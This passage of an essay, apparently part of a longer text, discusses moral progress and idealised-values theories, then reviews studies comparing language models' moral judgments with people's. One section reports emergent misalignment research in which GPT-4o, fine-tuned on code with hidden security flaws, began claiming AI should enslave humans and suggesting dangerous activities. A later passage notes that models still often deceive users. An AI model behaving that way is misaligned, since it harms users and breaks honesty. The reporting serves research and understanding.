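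Enslaved people also made slavery harder to sustain. They won their freedom by force in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before the act of 1833. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people rarely correct their own moral biases by reasoning alone, and that resistance from those they mistreat forces them to reconsider. Her argument supports Kitcher's emphasis on listening to excluded people, who may have to resist before others will listen.

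Abolition is weaker evidence for Huemer's view than the list of countries that now ban slavery suggests. Britain used treaties, payments and its navy to make other countries end the slave trade, and Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 after British warships entered its harbours. Some places acted independently, including Vermont in 1777 and Pennsylvania in 1780, but they belonged to the same network of Quakers, evangelicals and readers of Enlightenment philosophy. This history makes it doubtful that people were bound to find out that slavery was wrong, although it gives no reason to doubt that it was.

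### What people would judge if they knew more

If history depends partly on luck, the right way to extend people's values might be the way they would extend them under better conditions. Ideal-observer theories take this approach. Roderick Firth gave a well-known version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). In his version, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is consistent but otherwise a normal human being.

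Each condition rules out a familiar source of error. The villager who wanted to hang witches lacked facts. Jamaican planters knew far more about plantations than the petitioners in Manchester did, but they had money at stake. Their case suggests that knowledge without impartiality may achieve little. Requiring impartiality also raises a problem for the theory, because an observer with no special attachments already favours Singer's side. Someone who thinks parents should put their own children first can reasonably ask why a person without attachments should decide the matter.

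Other versions start from the values people actually have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed one as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted the system to be more cautious if the prediction was uncertain, if a person's wishes contradicted one another, or if the result was so far from a person's present values that it would be hard to explain to them.

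These proposals assume that reflection leads to roughly the same place whatever the order of its steps. It may not. Imagine a woman who holds three beliefs, from the least to the most firm:

- It is acceptable to kill pigs for food.
- It is wrong to kill any animal that can suffer.
- It is acceptable to kill rats that spread disease.

Whenever she notices a conflict between two beliefs, she gives up the one she holds less firmly. If she thinks about pigs first, she gives up eating pork. Later she thinks about rats and gives up the principle that was her reason for stopping. If she thinks about rats first, she gives up the principle and never has a reason to question pork. She starts with the same beliefs and follows the same rule both times, but she ends up accepting the killing of pigs only if she thinks about rats first.

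A defender can say that an ideal thinker would reconsider pork after giving up the principle, which in this example would lead both paths to the same conclusion. In practice, the woman might have come to find meat disgusting by then, like the moral vegetarians Rozin studied, and might not want to reconsider. Reflection can change the person reflecting, so each of her possible later selves could sincerely endorse the path that led to it.

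Different starting points cause a similar difficulty, which reflective equilibrium also faces. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. More information would make him better at it, and consistency would give him no reason to stop. Few people resemble Caligula, but people who rank loyalty above fairness might still disagree with those who do the opposite, however long both groups reflected. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, which may give different answers, and that nothing about the person settles which one has authority. People would have to choose between them using the values they already have.

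Yudkowsky's rule of acting only on agreement avoids some of this trouble by leaving disputed questions open. Its usefulness depends on how much people's extrapolated wishes overlap. They might agree about slavery and famine but not about the cases where a rule is most needed, such as the status of Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears or the patient on the ventilator. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that a brief pause for reflection didn't remove order effects. Years of reflection might erase them, or small early differences might grow as each conclusion shaped the next.

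## How language models judge moral cases, compared with people

Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that could work out how people's values would develop. Nobody has built one, but many people already ask language models for moral advice. These are AI systems that answer questions in ordinary text, and developers make them in two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts the next word well in a huge collection of human writing. In post-training, they adjust the weights again so that the model gives answers that human or AI raters prefer.

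It is harder to tell whether a case is new to a model than to a person, because the model's training text probably includes many discussions of runaway trains and scarce organs. Results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in the studies below are from early 2026, and many are a year or two older, so a mistake by one of them is weak evidence about current models.

### Agreement on everyday dilemmas

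Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models with users of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They used 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024, with about 32 human verdicts on each. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, and calculated:

gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

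The best single models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini, had an average gap of 0.25, and Anthropic's Claude models had an average gap of 0.28. Models matched people well when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. When commenters split about evenly, the gap for the OpenAI models rose to about 0.34, and the verdict they favoured was usually "acceptable". On a dilemma that divided people 50 to 50, a gap that size would mean the model gave one verdict 84 per cent of the time.

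This compares one model with a crowd, and one person would also differ from a crowd. In the kidney experiments, people gave their usual answer to a close pair 86 per cent of the time. By the same formula, someone that consistent would be 0.36 away from an evenly divided population. On hard cases, then, a model looks much like one fairly consistent person, which is a problem mainly for anyone who treats its answers as a summary of what people think. Combining all the models' answers reduced the average gap only to 0.22, so models from different companies probably tend to agree with one another where people disagree.

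The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten values they mentioned most made up 82 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and 6 per cent of people's. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values that people often raise on the topic, the models' verdicts matched people's much more closely, so the models could use a wider range of values than they did by default.

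Part of the gap may come from the method. The commenters read the original posts, while the models read retellings that GPT-4o mini wrote to disguise where the posts came from. The retellings could have left out details that mattered to the commenters.

Language models also differ from people in how serious they rate different wrongs. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene, a student copies a classmate's answers. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, models generally rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The difference was largest for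 loyalty. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the American average than the smaller or earlier models did.

Liberal Americans also differ from the average in this direction, so being further from it doesn't make a model less human. Some of the difference could reflect changes in American opinion since 2015, when the single sample of human ratings was published. The models also lean towards the concerns that, according to Strimling and colleagues, drive long-term changes in public opinion. But developers deliberately train models to avoid causing harm, so this tendency isn't evidence that models can predict how opinion will change.

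### Small changes of wording

Framing experiments reword a case without changing the facts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) instead changed a few words of a scenario, sometimes a single letter, so that its meaning changed a great deal. They used 30 of the 464 moral scenarios for which earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings and those of GPT-3.5. In the table, negative ratings mean that an act is wrong and positive ratings mean that it is good.

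| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
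| Copying a classmate's exam answers → a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

People changed their verdicts in the first three cases, while GPT-4o mini's ratings barely changed. In the last case, its rating changed more than theirs. Schröder and colleagues had predicted that models would react less than people. They argue that because a model learns from sequences of words, we should expect it to treat similar wording alike even when the meanings differ. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, also rated the altered scenarios differently from people.

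GPT-4o mini clearly failed the beard case, and a high correlation on well-known scenarios had hidden this failure. But it was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and larger models may well respond correctly to the change. If the theoretical argument is right, newer models should keep failing on freshly altered scenarios, even if they pass the published ones. The test is easy to repeat, so researchers could check this with each new release.

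### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with representative samples of Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models favoured the common good more than people did. In dilemmas about breaking a moral rule for a better outcome, they showed a stronger omission bias than people. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question without changing the choice.

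*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first question, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the respondent decides whether to ask them to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the respondent decides whether to stop them. Anyone who wants the deer put down should answer yes and then no, and anyone who doesn't should answer no and then yes. Answering no to both means not intervening, whatever then happens to the deer.

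| Model | Two noes | Two yeses | Same outcome preferred both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The numbers in the first six names are model sizes in billions of weights. In all three families, the larger model was more consistent. This fits the idea that some of the bias is a weakness of small models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have a different problem, a leaning towards action.

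The percentages overstate how often the models would answer no both times on an ordinary set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose cases on which a model playing five kinds of philosopher had disagreed with itself. The average rate of answering no both times was 30 per cent on these cases, but 17 per cent on a random selection. They tested no people. In their design, "no" always means doing nothing, so a preference for the word would look the same as a preference for inaction. Answering no both times also needn't be a mistake. Someone who thinks it worse to cause a death than to allow one, and who is unsure what is best for the deer, could reasonably leave the matter to the friend both times.

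### The reasons models give

Models usually explain their verdicts, often impressively. Kasat, Singh and colleagues graded such explanations in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), using Kohlberg's six proposed stages of moral development. At the first two stages, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the third and fourth, they think about what others expect and what the rules require, and at the last two they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights. The researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas and had other models grade more than 600 answers.

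The graders put 86 per cent of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of people's reasoning. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case of stolen food to 5.61 for the runaway trolley. Some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect that models learn from post-training how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way, a pattern they call moral ventriloquism.

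The similar scores are weak evidence for this. Two quite different arguments can both count as stage 5, so a model could pay close attention to each dilemma and still get the same score every time. The mismatched choices are more interesting, but Kohlberg graded people's reasons rather than their choices. A person could defend stealing food, or refusing to steal it, at any stage. The graders had to go beyond Kohlberg's scheme to assign a choice to a lower stage, and nobody checked their grades against those of human graders. Overall, the models' choices mostly matched their reasons. People can be inconsistent too, as Schwitzgebel found when he compared philosophy professors' views on eating meat with what they ate.

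*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that researchers have underestimated models. It re-examines MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of requirements for a good analysis. Models' free-form analyses had met only about 60 to 75 per cent of these requirements. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had, and measured how much of the philosophers' checklist each model's checklist covered.

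| Model | Free analysis | Model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' requirements were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After AI models rewrote these requirements, the average score for free analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. So a low score on the original checklist often meant only that a model had made the same point less specifically or taken a different but reasonable approach.

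Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better on the checklist task than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the task mainly measures how many familiar moral considerations a model can list, which is easier than deciding which ones matter most. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist and organising a sound analysis are different abilities. They also point out that no philosophers wrote free analyses for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether the models' original scores were better or worse than an expert's would have been.

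Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models whose weights are public. As a model reads a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers, its internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity for scenes about different moral concerns and calculated, for care and for each of the others:

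care direction = average activity on care scenes − average activity on other scenes

They then added the result back while the model was answering moral questions:

new activity = usual activity + α × care direction

Raising or lowering α predictably shifted the model's judgments about care. The directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity were distinct and matched the moral concerns that human readers found in Reddit posts. They appeared during pretraining, and post-training changed them only selectively.

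This is fairly good evidence that moral terms in a model's answers are connected to something that affects its verdicts. The directions might partly reflect subject matter, because scenes about loyalty tend to mention teams and employers. Yu and colleagues reduced that risk by also comparing the moral scenes with harmless breaches of convention. Their result doesn't refute the charge of ventriloquism, though, because a model could have a working concept of fairness and still offer a justification unrelated to how it reached its verdict, as Haidt thinks people often do.

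### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can change how it behaves in many others. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with code that contains security flaws, without warning the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and suggestions of dangerous activities for a bored user. On a set of selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

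The researchers then kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model malicious elsewhere. The model's later behavior therefore depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant, as well as on the code itself.

A learner who followed the size principle would have inferred the narrower rule "give users flawed code", which fits the examples as well as "harm people" does and covers far fewer cases. The model seems to have had a bias towards the wider rule, as the youngest children did in Partington and colleagues' experiment. One plausible explanation is that the people in human writing who secretly sabotage others are often malicious in other ways, so training a model to act like them also makes it more likely to do other harmful things.

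The effects of narrow training spread unevenly to other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the activity a question produced in a model before the training partly predicted how badly the model would answer it afterward. The training also shifted the model's activity in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions. Both findings suggest that the spread depends on associations the model had already formed.

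Emergent misalignment shows that conduct a model learns in one area can spread to cases far outside its training examples, but not that models extend values well. A programmer whose employer told them to hide flaws in software would not normally start praising tyrants, and would be reasoning badly if they did. Emergent misalignment also doesn't imply that training a model to be honest about code would make it kind to bored users, although some researchers hope for something like that.

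### The dispute over models and human values

Armstrong thinks people judge an unfamiliar case by noticing that it doesn't fit, choosing the relevant concepts and weighing them. In August 2026 he argued that models are good only at the weighing. His test adapts an ancient story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's version doesn't mention a chicken, and has Diogenes grip a small pale fellow by the neck and argue that he is too stupid to be human. Claude Fable 5 answered that the fellow was clearly human. It recognised the story and advised Diogenes to use a chicken instead, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow might be one.

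The example proves little, because it is a single question to a single model and the word "fellow" normally refers to a person. Armstrong thinks people who knew only those features would probably have reached the same verdict. A commenter objected that anyone watching Diogenes could have seen the chicken, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that a system for describing scenes might solve this case, but that similar failures would appear elsewhere. If every success counts only as a fix for one case, and every failure as proof of a missing skill, no result could count against him. He concedes that both sides can read the record as confirming their view. A fairer test would give people and models the same misleading descriptions and count how often each questioned them.

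Others in these online debates believe models extend human values about as far as people do, because they learned those values from human writing. They expect a model to become uncertain about a case that no society has faced, much as people would. They worry more that later training will distort what the model has learned. Yu and colleagues' finding that moral concepts form in pretraining supports part of this view, but not the claim that models can extend those concepts about as far as people do.

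Sceptics answer that a person facing a new case can still consult feelings such as compassion, whereas a model has only learned what people with those feelings wrote. Defenders of models reply that feelings are not enough, since for centuries people capable of compassion lived alongside slavery without objecting to it. Many came to condemn it through arguments and testimony, which a model can learn from. This reply is strong, but it applies only to arguments that somebody has already made. On a case nobody has written about, such as a new kind of semi-sentient pet, the model would have to produce its own equivalent of a first reaction.

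The AI researcher known as Davidad makes a bolder claim in *Dialogue*, an unedited online conversation, that recent models have grasped what goodness is. He thinks good is a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it captures something real. He thinks models came to grasp it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He accepts that models still often deceive their users, but compares them to a student who understands calculus and still makes mistakes in an exam. That student makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand it, and is more likely to improve with practice. He also cites emergent misalignment as evidence that models can carry moral concepts into new settings.

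His conversation partner denies that people or machines have discovered such a concept. He says people reason well about morality only in situations close to their ordinary experience, and models give contradictory answers depending on how a question is worded. If morality were like calculus, he argues, whole classes of moral problems would have accepted solutions, and questions such as abortion or euthanasia would not stay open for so long.

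Davidad's confidence comes largely from long conversations with models. His interlocutor's main objection is that these conversations also gradually train the person to find the model's way of talking convincing. This objection is serious because Davidad thinks question-and-answer tests can't detect a grasp of goodness at all, which rules out most of the evidence outsiders could check. He does make one testable prediction, that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

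In an essay on AI and what he calls human-like philosophy, Carlsmith describes philosophy as the practice by which people decide how their concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. He doesn't assume that there is one right way to extend moral concepts. Even if no way is objectively correct, people may still care whether an AI system uses theirs, though they can't fully describe it. If so, teaching a model ethics might be less like teaching it mathematics and more like raising it in a particular culture.

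Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to extend concepts as people would from the disposition to do so. A very capable system could know how people would apply the concept of manipulation to a new form of persuasion and still act on a different concept. He expects the ability to come with general progress, so he is more concerned about the disposition. Zhu and Lazar's checklists measure only ability. Emergent misalignment bears more on disposition, because training on several thousand examples of bad code presumably didn't remove GPT-4o's knowledge that enslaving people is wrong.

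An AI system whose dispositions differ slightly from ours, such as one with a slightly odd concept of honesty, could still agree with people almost all the time. Carlsmith points out that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is unacceptable. Differences would show up mainly in borderline cases, where people also disagree with each other and where, in Russo and colleagues' data, models matched people least.

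### How moral change reaches a model

People can revise a moral view at any time, but a language model's weights stay fixed between training runs. A user may argue a model into a different verdict, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, a released model has a settled disposition by design. Some products save notes about a user and include them in later conversations, which can preserve the change, but only for that user.

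Lasting change comes when developers train a new version. This resembles cohort replacement, because the new model replaces an old one whose judgments stay the same. Kirgis's results suggest that successive versions can move steadily in one direction. But human cohorts overlap for decades, so old and young have time to argue with and learn from one another. When a company replaces a model, millions of people may start getting different moral advice within days. Training mistakes and their corrections can spread just as fast.

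Fixed weights also tie a model's judgments to the period when its training text was written. If a model had been trained only on what Britons had written by 1780, its training text would have included many defences of the slave trade and none of the later petitions against it from Manchester. The model might have arrived at the case against the trade by extending what its sources said about liberty at home, as some people did. Otherwise it would have kept giving the old answers throughout the abolition campaign, until somebody retrained it and chose which of the new pamphlets to include.
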